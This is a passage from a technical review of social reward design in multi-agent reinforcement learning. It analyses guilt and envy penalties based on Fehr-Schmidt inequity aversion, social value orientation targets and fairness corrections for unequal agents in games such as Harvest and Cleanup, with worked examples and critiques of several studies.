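The self-sanctions in the berry game also compare the situation before and after an act, but Woodgate and Ajmeri use only the direction of the change. If positive and negative sanctions are equal in size, an agent could in principle earn three positive sanctions for three small improvements, undo them all in one step for a single negative sanction, and start again. If the sanction also reflected the size of the change, with discounting, it would become potential-based shaping and prevent this, but it could no longer make a self-interested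 agent share.

Learned shaping rewards can also trap agents in loops. Abboud and Gal's ARMS system learns a reward by ranking whole episodes by their extrinsic return. They prove that the learned reward preserves the equilibria if it ranks episodes in exactly the same order as the extrinsic return does. In path-finding games, ARMS helped agents learn from rare rewards. But when the agents explored too little, they fell into repetitive cycles that the learned reward then reinforced. More exploration reduced this cycling.

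Shaping could help learners reach a restrained equilibrium instead of a worse one when fear is their only motive to defect, as on the open Harvest map. In Cleanup, however, the motive is greed, and no choice of potential function changes that.

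## Guilt and envy as rewards in Harvest and Cleanup

A reward based on inequity aversion doesn't require the designer to decide beforehand which acts deserve a reward, as a bonus for donating or for sparing an apple does. The designer subtracts a penalty for any gap between an agent's earnings and those of the others, whether the agent is ahead or behind. This intrinsic reward is never above zero, so an agent can't accumulate it by standing next to an apple. The agent can only shrink the penalty, by changing how much it eats, helping others to eat, or taking points away from whoever is ahead.

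Hughes and colleagues built this reward for Harvest and Cleanup in 2018. They compare the penalty for being behind to envy and the penalty for being ahead to guilt. Calling an agent "envious" or "guilty" here means only that its learning signal includes the corresponding penalty.

### The Fehr-Schmidt utility

The formula comes from economics. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people in laboratory experiments act selfishly in some games and cooperate in others. They assumed that some people care only about their own payoff, while others maximise

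U_i = x_i − α_i/(N−1) · Σ_j max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i/(N−1) · Σ_j max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is person i's payoff in money, N is the number of people, and the sums run over everyone except i. The envy weight α_i applies to those who earn more than i, and the guilt weight β_i to those who earn less. Dividing by N − 1 keeps both terms from growing with group size.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is no stronger than envy and that the guilt weight β lies between 0 and 1. In a pair, the person ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other if their guilt weight is 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt consider a weight of 1 implausible because someone with that weight who is ahead would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on envy. With an envy weight of 4, the person behind would give up a dollar to reduce the other's payoff by $1.25.

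*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players cannot punish each other, mutual cooperation gives each 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Guilt weakens the motive of greed by reducing the lone defector's payoff to 5 − 5β. Once β exceeds 0.4, this is less than 3, and cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator. Envy strengthens the motive of fear because it lowers the exploited cooperator's payoff from 0 to −5α, which makes cooperating riskier.

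In larger groups, cooperation depends on whether people can punish. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game without punishment in which n players put money into a common pot, and each unit in the pot pays every player an amount a, which is less than 1. A player with a + β below 1 never contributes. If there are more than a(n − 1)/2 such players, nobody contributes, because the others would envy the free-riders too much. With five players and a = 0.5, two such players are enough to end all contributions.

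Now let each player see the contributions and pay c for every unit taken away from somebody else. A single player can then sustain full contributions from a group that is otherwise entirely selfish, provided that a + β is at least 1 for that player and

c < α / ((n − 1)(1 + α))

The first condition makes the enforcer willing to contribute, and the second makes the threat of punishment credible. In Harvest and Cleanup, an agent that fires the fining beam loses 1 point and its target loses 50, so c is 0.02. In a group of five, an envy weight of about 0.09 would satisfy the second condition. An equilibrium in which nobody contributes is still possible.

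The experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected fit this contrast. Without punishment, 73% of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter that allowed punishment, about 80% contributed everything they had.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The formula assumes that everyone receives one payoff at the same time. In Harvest, agents eat apples at different times, so comparing their rewards at each step would be almost meaningless.

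Comparing rewards step by step can't distinguish an equal partner from one that takes everything. Suppose two agents each eat one apple every ten steps, five steps apart. Whenever the second agent eats, it is one point ahead on that step, so the first agent receives an envy penalty. The first agent would receive the same penalty if it never ate at all.

Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent a running total that fades over time. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write it as

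e_i(t) = γλ · e_i(t−1) + r_i(t)

where r_i(t) is the extrinsic reward, γ the discount factor and λ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent then learns from

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N−1) · Σ_j max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ_j max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

This is the Fehr-Schmidt utility, except that the two comparisons use smoothed rewards. The agent's own reward term is not smoothed. Every agent can observe every other agent's smoothed reward at each step.

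Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, used λ = 0.95 when they trained guilty agents for comparison. Together with a discount factor of 0.99, this means that a smoothed reward keeps 94% of its value from one step to the next and halves in about 11 steps. In the example with two agents, the gaps that the first agent envies now add up to about 2.6 over ten steps if it eats as often as its partner, and to about 16.8 if it never eats. (These are totals before multiplying by the envy weight.)

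Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their best results with 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. Smoothing multiplies the effect of the small guilt weight, because the agent receives the penalty again on every step until the gap fades. If an agent is ahead of all the others and stays ahead, eating one more apple adds a total guilt penalty of about 0.73 points after discounting, which leaves 0.27 of the apple's one point. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) later replaced the search over weights with simulated evolution.

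Envy grows in the same way. When a rival that is already ahead eats one more apple, an envious agent in a group of five loses about 18 points over time. This gives the agent a strong reason to eat faster, since each apple it eats narrows the gap by one, and a much stronger reason to use the beam, which narrows the gap by 49.

### One greedy agent among five

Suppose a greedy agent has a smoothed reward of 10 and the other four agents have 2 each. The greedy agent is 8 points ahead of each of the others, so with the weights above, its guilt is 0.05/4 × 32 = 0.4. Each of the others is 8 points behind the greedy agent and level with the rest, so its envy is 5/4 × 8 = 10.

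One of the four then pays 1 point to fine the greedy agent 50. Ignoring the fading of old rewards, the numbers change as follows:

| Agent | Smoothed reward before | Inequity loss before | Smoothed reward after | Inequity loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy agent | 10 | 0.4 | −40 | 208.8 |
| Agent that fires | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Each of the other three | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |

Most of the remaining 4.3 is envy of the three bystanders, who are now one point ahead of the shooter. The shooter loses one point but reduces its inequity loss by 5.7, for a net gain of 4.7 on the same step. The shot is therefore worthwhile even if the target learns nothing and the patch doesn't recover. A self-interested agent would benefit from punishment only through those uncertain later effects.

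The bystanders gain 9.5 each and lose nothing, so they still do better than the shooter. Envy leaves agents tempted to let others punish, but the temptation is less harmful because an agent that expects nobody else to fire now has a good reason to do it. If the other four are level, firing brings the shooter an immediate net gain when the leader is more than about 4.2 points ahead. With λ = 0.95, a rival reaches that lead by eating about one apple more than the others every four steps.

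The table also points to the danger of revenge. If the greedy agent is envious too, the fine leaves it with a loss of almost 209 on that step, which it can reduce by nearly 50 by fining any of the others. Revenge therefore relieves far more envy than the original punishment did, and the formula doesn't take into account whether the new target has done anything wrong. Fehr and Schmidt chose not to model intentions explicitly, to keep their theory simple, and the version for learning agents doesn't model them explicitly either.

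### The argument from short-term payoffs

Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system" for later harm. In an intertemporal social dilemma, by definition, defecting earns the most over the next few steps, so a defector pulls ahead of the cooperators long before the patch dies or the river fills with waste. At that point, a defector whose reward includes guilt receives a penalty, and so do cooperators whose rewards include envy, which gives them a reason to fine the defector. No agent has to learn that eating an apple now leads to a bare patch hundreds of steps later.

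A little algebra shows how far this goes for guilt. Suppose that a defector earns d over the next few steps and each cooperator earns c, with d greater than c. Guilt lowers the defector's payoff to

d − β(d − c)

For any guilt weight below 1, this is still more than c. So if an agent's choice doesn't affect what the others earn in the short term, guilt shrinks the gain from defecting but doesn't eliminate it. The gain can disappear only if the others soon lose from the agent's defection or soon benefit from its cooperation, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma example.

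Hughes and colleagues add that a smaller gain may be enough to keep learners cooperating. An agent has to find a defecting policy by trial and error, and it carries out that policy badly at first. If these early attempts lose more reward than defecting would gain, the agent has no reason to switch. This could explain why guilty agents go on cooperating once they have started, but not how they start.

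### Guilt works in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a method in which one part of a neural network estimates the expected return and another part chooses actions. Each agent learned separately, from 24 copies of the game running in parallel. Without an intrinsic reward, agents failed to reach a good group outcome in either game.

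In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents came to divide the labour, with two of them consistently cleaning large amounts of waste. The group's collective return was much higher than that of the self-interested agents. The guilty agents did not rely on fining each other with the beam, which would have increased their guilt by putting the target 50 points further behind.

Guilt encourages cleaning because cleaning soon produces apples for other agents to eat. In the calculation with λ = 0.95, an agent that is ahead of everyone gains 0.27 from eating another apple itself. If a companion that is behind eats the apple instead, the agent that is ahead gains 0.18, because the gap between them narrows. Two apples for such companions are therefore worth more to it than one of its own, and a bout of cleaning can produce several. Hughes and colleagues write that agents soon discover by trial and error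 that cleaning is the fastest way to get rid of the guilt penalty.

Hughes and colleagues found that guilt helps only if a large share of the group has it, and the same reasoning suggests why. Selfish agents eat the apples that the cleaning produces and soon overtake the cleaner in reward. The cleaner then has nobody to feel guilty towards, so it goes back to collecting apples. It is less clear why the same two agents kept cleaning in the all-guilty groups, because their guilt should also fade as they fall behind. Based on the formula alone, we would expect agents to take turns.

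Envy brought no improvement in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine a companion that eats without cleaning, but the fine only makes eating less attractive. Cleaning is just one of many responses the target might try, and it could also wander about, hide from the beam or stay out of range. Hughes and colleagues argue that punishment may encourage an agent to explore but doesn't make cleaning itself more rewarding.

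Envy also discourages the agents that do clean. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), a study of people playing Cleanup, found that participants who contributed more than the rest of their group collected fewer apples. A cleaner therefore usually has fewer apples than the others, which is when the envy penalty is largest. At the start of an episode, the river is full of waste and nobody has eaten, so all rewards are equal and envy provides no signal.

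### Envy works in Harvest

In Harvest the results were reversed. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than self-interested ones in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Envious agents improved all three much more, and one envious agent among five was enough to do this. It fined agents that took too many apples, which made the supply last longer.

In Harvest, restraint means not eating apples, which does little to relieve guilt. Leaving an apple helps another agent soon only if that agent eats it, and then the patch isn't protected. The new apples that might grow nearby come too late to help in the short term. Hughes and colleagues also describe the guilt signal in Harvest as noisy, because it depends on the exact arrangement of apples around each agent, which changes quickly.

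A more basic difficulty is that inequity aversion can protect a resource only if overuse makes some agents richer than others along the way. If all agents strip the orchard at the same speed, their rewards are equal, and neither guilt nor envy penalizes them. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, by Wei, Ogura and colleagues, reports a two-agent Harvest experiment in which selfish agents used up nearly all the apples while reaching an equality score of 0.99.

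With five agents, some evidently got ahead, which was enough to make an envious agent act. It fines the greedy agent when and where that agent overharvests. The other four need no intrinsic reward to respond, because losing 50 points gives them enough reason to change their behaviour. This matches Fehr and Schmidt's result that one envious enforcer can control a selfish group. However, their theorem concerns players who reason about a credible threat, whereas these agents had to experience the fines.

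Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation in Harvest "grossly inefficient" because the group lost a huge amount of its reward to fines. They compare this to laboratory experiments in which people also spend heavily on punishing each other. The envious agent, however, has no reason to keep fines small, because its envy penalty falls when the target's score drops, even if a much smaller fine would have deterred the target just as well.

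When only one agent in a group is envious, the formula gives the others no reason to retaliate. In a group of five envious agents, however, any agent that has just lost 50 points has a strong reason to hit another, so retaliation could account for part of the loss in such groups.

### What happens when the signal comes late

Inequity aversion might help because it changes what is worthwhile for an agent, or because it gives the agent earlier feedback about which actions cause trouble. To separate these explanations, Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward for guilty agents in Cleanup and for envious agents in Harvest.

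In Cleanup, delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return. In Harvest, agents learned to police overconsumption effectively only if the envy it caused was immediate.

This is the best evidence in the study that timing matters. A learner with a discount factor of 0.99 still counts a penalty at 61% of its full value if it arrives 50 steps late. If only the size of the penalties mattered, a moderate delay should have weakened the effect, but it removed it. A late penalty can also discourage the wrong action, because it arrives while the agent is doing something else, perhaps cleaning. The experiment shows that inequity penalties must come promptly to help, but not that agents with prompt penalties have learned anything about the distant consequences of their actions.

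### Giving and taking at the press of a button

Hughes and colleagues also checked whether the two terms produce the behaviour economists associate with them. They built three small games in which two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

- In *Dictate apples*, one agent starts with all the apples and can send those it hasn't eaten to the other.
- In *Give apples*, the agent with twice as many apples can create more for the other at no cost to itself.
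- In *Take apples*, the agent with fewer apples can destroy those the other hasn't eaten yet.

A self-interested agent gains nothing by pressing any of these buttons, and the self-interested learners did not press them. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in the two giving games, even in *Dictate apples*, where pressing could only reduce their own extrinsic reward. Envious agents pressed the button in *Take apples*, which destroyed food without giving it to anyone else.

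The first result resembles human behaviour in the dictator game, where a person decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger and most people give between 10% and 50%. The last result shows that the envy term encourages lowering the leader's reward even when this helps no one. In Harvest, doing so also protects the apples, because the leader is usually the one taking too many, but in *Take apples* it is purely destructive.

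### Later tests with other learners

Other researchers have used these agents mostly as a baseline for their own methods, and the results are less favourable. In *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023) trained five guilty agents in Cleanup with the original guilt weight of 0.05, but used PPO instead of A3C and didn't tune its settings. The guilty agents reached a collective reward of 432, compared with 484 for agents without an intrinsic reward. In Harvest, with four agents and A3C, guilty agents reached 495, compared with 622 for agents without an intrinsic reward.

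The Harvest result is not very surprising, since guilt had little effect there in the 2018 experiments. The Cleanup result contradicts the original finding. The different learning algorithm is a plausible cause, but the comparison can't isolate its effect.

Wei and colleagues tested inequity aversion with pairs of agents. In a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, inequity-averse pairs earned a combined 0.14 points per step and selfish pairs 0.12. Both agents cleaned regularly in only two of ten runs. In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned less than the selfish one (0.43 against 0.49), though each method had only one training run. Wei and colleagues argue that inequity aversion uses rewards that agents have already received, and that this causes problems when rewards depend heavily on chance. Their own agents, which apply a preference for altruism and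 equality to whole future returns, earned 0.31 in Cleanup and 0.72 in Harvest.

They describe their inequity-averse agents as comparing rewards from the previous time step. If this means they left out the smoothed total, which Hughes and colleagues introduced to solve the problem of mismatched timing, their agents would have faced that problem and the test would be unfair.

Yang and colleagues also used guilty agents as a baseline on two small Cleanup maps. These agents learned to obtain apples but kept competing for them instead of dividing the work.

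Guilt has therefore not been a reliable remedy in Cleanup across learning algorithms and group sizes. None of these three studies retested the most striking result of 2018, in which one envious agent policed four selfish ones in Harvest.

### Easy to exploit

The formula leaves guilty agents open to exploitation. A selfish agent among four guilty ones can stay in the apple field and eat the apples that the others' cleaning produces. Its reward has no guilt term to push it towards the river, and the guilty agents have no envy term to push them to fine it. The selfish agent therefore does better than the guilty ones, so anyone free to choose an agent's reward would do best to leave out guilt and let the others' agents clean.

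Envious agents are harder to exploit, but they can punish the wrong agents. An agent that tends a dense patch carefully may harvest more than its neighbours because of its restraint, but an envious neighbour responds only to the larger harvest.

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi raise a related objection, that guilt depends only on how much companions have earned and not on how they earned it. A companion that cleaned the river and one that did nothing count the same if they have eaten the same number of apples. They therefore have each agent estimate how much every companion has changed its surroundings, by predicting the next observation with and without that companion. The agent then multiplies the companion's smoothed reward by this impact, a number between 0 and 1, before comparing rewards. Agents trained this way scored 663 in Cleanup and 686 in Harvest, more than both the guilty agents and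 those without an intrinsic reward.

The remedy scales down the reward of a companion with little impact, which makes it look poorer than it is and increases the others' guilt towards it. Guilt is therefore strongest towards the agents that contribute least, which may get more agents to clean but gives a free-rider even less reason to change. In one trained group that the researchers watched, a single agent travelled between the river and the field, while the others stayed among the apples and none of them used the fining beam.

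The guilt and envy rewards also depend on information that agents may not have. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe the smoothed rewards of all the others, including those outside its field of view. Demir and colleagues consider this constant access unrealistic in many settings. They also question the assumption that a gap in rewards reflects a difference in cooperation, since some agents earn less even when all behave the same way.

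## Fairness rewards when agents differ

One agent may earn more than another because it strips the patches of apples, or because it is faster, reaches further or gets more from each apple. Agents can also differ in their intrinsic rewards. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) created such differences on purpose in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*.

### A target for dividing rewards

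Social value orientation (SVO) is a term from social psychology for how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. McKee and colleagues turn it into an angle:

θ = arctan(r̄ / r_i)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the others, both smoothed over time as in the inequity-aversion reward. The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. The designer gives each agent a target angle θ_SVO, and the agent learns from

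U_i = r_i − w · |θ_SVO − θ|

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 3 and the others average 1. Its angle is about 18°, so an agent with a target of 45° is 27° off. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards. A group of equals is at 45° whether each agent eats ten apples or a hundred.

McKee and colleagues tested this reward in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode. All 30 agents had the same target in uniform populations, while in mixed populations the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table gives the average collective return, fines included.

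| Mean target | HarvestPatch, uniform | HarvestPatch, mixed | Cleanup, uniform | Cleanup, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° (selfish) | 588 | – | −10 | – |
| 15° | – | 553 | – | 0 |
| 30° | – | 659 | – | 2 |
| 45° (equal shares) | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 60° | – | 861 | – | 319 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

Aiming for equal shares barely improved results in either game, perhaps because a group can meet that target while everyone earns little. Uniform altruists did best in HarvestPatch, but their equality score was only 0.29, compared with 0.97 for the uniform 45° populations. Altruists can't all reach 90°, because some of them have to eat the apples. Most supported the group and earned little, while a few specialised in eating. The mixed 75° populations shared more evenly, with equality scores of 0.76 in HarvestPatch and 0.87 in Cleanup.

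McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median returns, which a few agents with high returns cannot inflate. The median was about 1.8 times as high in mixed populations as in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 3.4 times as high in Cleanup. They credit the diversity of targets, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. They tested no uniform population at 75°, and one with this milder form of altruism might have done as well as the mixed populations. At 45°, the only mean that both kinds of population share, mixing made little difference. Comparing the mixed HarvestPatch populations with one another gives better evidence. When their mean target was high, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median return. Cleanup showed no clear effect of this kind.

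The targets changed how agents behaved. In one successful mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple of a patch, kept further apart and cleaned more waste. They also set off for the river while they could still see apples.

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) instead used the angle to set the two weights in the reward r_i cos θ_SVO + r̄ sin θ_SVO. This version does grow when everyone earns more. Mixed targets again produced varied behaviour, including in games where the main difficulty is settling on the better of several equilibria. In those games, a selfish agent trained against the varied partners learned to adapt to each partner, but in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma it learned a single policy that ignored its partner's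 behaviour.

### When a higher income is not greed

In these experiments, agents differed only in their targets. An apple was worth the same to all of them, and they could all do the same things. Demir and colleagues ask what happens to fairness rewards without that assumption. They start with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. The entries are years in prison, written as negative rewards for the first and second prisoner:

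| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the first gets its worst possible outcome, −3, and the second gets its best, −5. Because the second prisoner's reward is still lower, the Fehr-Schmidt formula assigns envy to the defector and guilt to the prisoner it exploited.

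The main correction places each agent's smoothed reward e_i within that agent's own range:

ê_i = (e_i − e_i^min) / (e_i^max − e_i^min)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values the agent has had so far. The social penalty compares the normalised values, which lie between 0 and 1, and the extrinsic reward is unchanged. If each prisoner's outcomes are rescaled in the same way, the exploited prisoner gets 0 and the defector gets 1.

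Demir and colleagues also multiply each agent's envy and guilt weights by a number φ_i, which is usually larger for agents with more influence on the game. Each agent receives the current normalised values of the agents it can see, along with those agents' latest information about the rest, instead of everyone's smoothed reward. This removes the need for a central source, but agents still have to report their own values truthfully.

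### One able agent among five

In a hypothetical group, one able agent gets 1.5 points per apple and four ordinary agents get 0.5. All five eat one apple each on every tenth step, and they always leave enough for the patches to recover. With the settings Demir and colleagues used, a smoothed reward keeps about 89% of its value from one step to the next, so under a steady income it averages about 9.2 times the income per step. The able agent earns an average of 0.15 points per step, so its smoothed reward averages 0.15 × 9.2 = 1.38. Each ordinary agent's averages 0.46.

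Their weights for Harvest were 3 for envy and 0.05 for guilt. Although all five agents are equally restrained, before the correction each ordinary agent has an average envy penalty of 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.69 per step, about 14 times its income from apples. The able agent loses almost a third of its income to guilt.

An ordinary but greedy agent that eats three apples every ten steps would also have an average smoothed reward of 1.38. If it replaced the able agent, the original formula would give the same average penalties as before.

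| Agent | Apples per ten steps | Points per apple | Average smoothed reward | Average after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, restrained | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Able, restrained | 1 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary, greedy, evenly spaced | 3 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary, greedy, three steps in a row | 3 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.70 |

The last column gives the values once the pattern has settled. The able agent's lead disappears. Since all five restrained agents eat on the same steps, their normalised values are equal throughout and there is no penalty. The evenly spaced greedy agent still has a lead of 0.22.

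But that lead comes from how steadily it eats, not how much, since an agent that takes the same three apples in a quick burst is only 0.07 ahead. The formula bases an agent's range on what it has earned, not on what it could have earned with restraint, so an agent that has always been greedy is compared only with its own greedy past. The correction therefore stops the able agent from being wrongly treated as greedy, but it also weakens the signal that the greedy agent is taking too much.

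Mohamed and colleagues' method, in which an agent values others' experiences using its own reward function, suggests another remedy. An ordinary agent would count only 0.5 points for each of the able agent's apples, so the able agent would not appear to be ahead, but the greedy agent still would.

### The asymmetric games

Demir and colleagues built four games to test their changes. Two are versions of Harvest with ten agents and a time-out beam. In one, five agents get 1.5 points per apple and five get 0.5. In the other, apples are worth the same to everyone but five agents have a wider beam.

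The other two are versions of Coins, in which two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour makes the partner lose points. In the first version, a coin is worth 1.5 points to one agent and 0.5 to the other, and the penalties are scaled to match. In the second, when one particular agent takes its partner's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.

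In Harvest with unequal apples, standard inequity aversion gave low-reward agents such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With the SVO reward, both types fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time removed from the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents targeted the high-reward agents to narrow the gap. In the worked example, removal narrows the gap because an able agent in time-out earns nothing, and its smoothed reward falls to the ordinary level in about ten steps.

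The corrected rewards removed this difference in time-outs and made the apples last longer than the SVO reward did. They also removed the gap between agents with wide and normal beams, which inequity aversion had increased. In Coins with unequal rewards, agents with the corrected inequity-aversion reward learned to collect only their own coins, while agents with the original reward cooperated only partially.

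These results, from ten runs per method, show that the three changes work in combination. Demir and colleagues never tested them separately, so it's unclear how much of the effect comes from normalising rewards. The multipliers φ could matter a great deal. In Harvest with unequal apples, the designers set them by hand to 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward ones. This solves part of the problem in advance, because it relies on the designer knowing which agents have the advantage.

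### Rewarding altruism and equality together

Normalising changes how agents compare incomes, but their social reward still consists only of penalties for gaps. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces the penalties with a single quantity that grows when anyone earns more and grows fastest when the poorer agents do. For two agents with positive returns, it is

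u = (α · R_self^ρ + (1 − α) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight on the agent's own return is α. With ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ penalize inequality more, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, only the smaller return matters. The agent applies the same formula separately to negative returns and subtracts the result.

In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An agent's utility is 3.4 if it gets 10 and its partner gets 2, 6 if both get 6, and 6.5 if it gets 2 and its partner gets 10. These agents therefore somewhat prefer the outcome where their partner gets more to the equal one.

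R is the discounted return from the current step onwards, and agents learn from u instead of their own return. An agent that spares an apple can therefore get credit for what its partner eats much later, although that credit is mixed with the effects of everything else both agents do.

In the harder Cleanup, both partners cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs with the combined reward and in two of ten with inequity aversion. When the cleaning beam was reliable, the counts were six and three. The combined reward also produced a higher equality score in the harder game (0.77 against 0.60).

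A third kind of pair, in which each agent learned from the average of both rewards, helps explain the result. These pairs cleaned almost as much in total as those with the combined reward, but one agent did all the cleaning in every run, and they earned 0.18 points per step instead of 0.31. Wei and colleagues also varied the two parameters separately. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning, while more weight on equality spread the cleaning more evenly without increasing the total. In Harvest, altruism stopped the decline in returns. Equality made little difference there except at the extreme value of ρ = −10, which still did not fully prevent the decline. Restraint in Harvest therefore seems to come from valuing the other agents' future harvests rather than from fairness.

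Wei and colleagues tested only identical agents, but in principle their reward avoids the worst error in the asymmetric games. Since u rises with every agent's return, an ordinary agent gains nothing from a more able partner's loss, so it has no incentive to knock that partner out just to narrow a gap. The ordinary agent also has little incentive to punish a greedy partner, and Wei and colleagues report that their agents tended not to punish free-riders.

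### A guilt penalty from human data

Wei and colleagues found their α and ρ by search, as most designers do with social weights. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the weight from human data instead. Their data come from the experiments in Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*. Participants chose between a guaranteed sum and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes they chose only for themselves, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants rated their happiness every few rounds.

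Gädeke and colleagues found that participants were less happy after a partner's bad lottery result if they, rather than the partner, had chosen the lottery. The researchers call this difference a guilt effect. Brain scans linked it to activity in the left anterior insula, a region that earlier studies had associated with guilt.

Mehta and Shah related changes in happiness to the number of good and bad outcomes of each kind, without using the brain scans. They then estimated the extra drop in happiness when the participant was responsible for a partner's loss. The estimate was 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, which is compatible with no effect or with one several times larger in either direction.

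They then trained two agents in a similar lottery game. An agent that chooses the lottery learns from

(r_own − w · max(0, EV − r_partner)) / 30

where EV is the lottery's expected value and w is the guilt weight. Mehta and Shah put 1.118 in for w without converting it. But the estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is a number of reward points per point of the partner's shortfall. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same procedure would have given a weight of about 0.11.

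| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 46% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48% |

The imported weight gave the closest match to human behaviour, but Mehta and Shah compared it only with three fixed values, not a tuned one. Safe choices increased with the weight throughout, so a search would probably have found an equally good or better match slightly above 1.118. They also ran training only once for each weight.

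Guilt is a doubtful explanation for the human figure. The high and low prizes differ from the expected value by about 15 points on average, and the partner gets the low one half the time. A weight of 1.118 therefore lowers the agent's expected reward by about 8.4 points per lottery, so the agent should take the lottery only if its expected value exceeds the safe sum by more than that. Ordinary risk aversion has the same effect. Gädeke and colleagues found that people took nearly the same risks when choosing only for themselves, with no partner to feel guilty about. The penalty may just be making up for the agents' lack of risk aversion.

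In the human study, Gädeke and colleagues compared several models of participants' happiness. In the scanner experiment, a model based on who was responsible for the partner's surprise gains and losses explained 43% of the variation in happiness. A model based on income gaps, with separate terms for guilt and envy, explained 41%. The difference is small, but it suggests that a guilt reward should depend on whether an agent caused another's loss. Such a reward would not penalise an able agent merely for being ahead.

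### Does helping persist as its cost rises?

If income is a poor guide to conduct, a researcher can look at what an agent is willing to give up. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) gradually increased what agents had to give up to help, to see when they would stop.

In their game, a tall agent can pick any fruit and eats both red and yellow. A short agent can eat only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees and often fails to pick fruit even from shrubs. The tall agent helps by picking a yellow fruit that the short one has tried and failed to pick, then dropping it for the short one to eat. A desert without fruit separates the red fruit from the yellow, and the wider it is, the longer the tall agent goes without eating while crossing it.

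Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents with guilt weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in deserts up to 15 cells wide, then tested them at other widths, up to 20 cells. During the tests, the agents had to adjust using their memory of the current episode, without further training. The agent with the highest weight consistently helped most as the desert widened. The one with the lowest weight stopped helping as soon as helping put it at a disadvantage.

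We would expect this result from the guilt weights, so it mainly shows that the test can detect a difference the designers built in. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the first agent was more moral, since an agent that is slow to change any habit might also keep helping. They therefore require a second test, in which the agent does respond to the rising cost of a morally neutral act, but they did not run it.

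A similar test for restraint in Harvest could raise the value of the last apple in a patch while later apples stay at 1 point. In the lone-apple calculation, one of five sharers with no fear of theft gets 1.2 points by leaving the apple. A self-interested agent should therefore eat it once it is worth more than 1.2. An agent with a single bonus of 0.8 for leaving it should wait until it is worth more than 2. The difference between these two values measures how much the intrinsic reward adds to restraint.

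The fining beam would have to be off during the test, because otherwise the agent might leave the apple only to avoid a fine. For the neutral comparison, the researchers could add fruit that never regrows, so leaving it protects nothing. An agent that takes this fruit as its value rises, but still spares the last apple of a patch, is responding to the harm and not just following a habit. The stopping points would also have to be measured in reward, not apples, because an able agent that leaves an apple worth 1.5 gives up three times as much as an ordinary one that leaves an apple worth 0.5.

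## Where the social reward comes from

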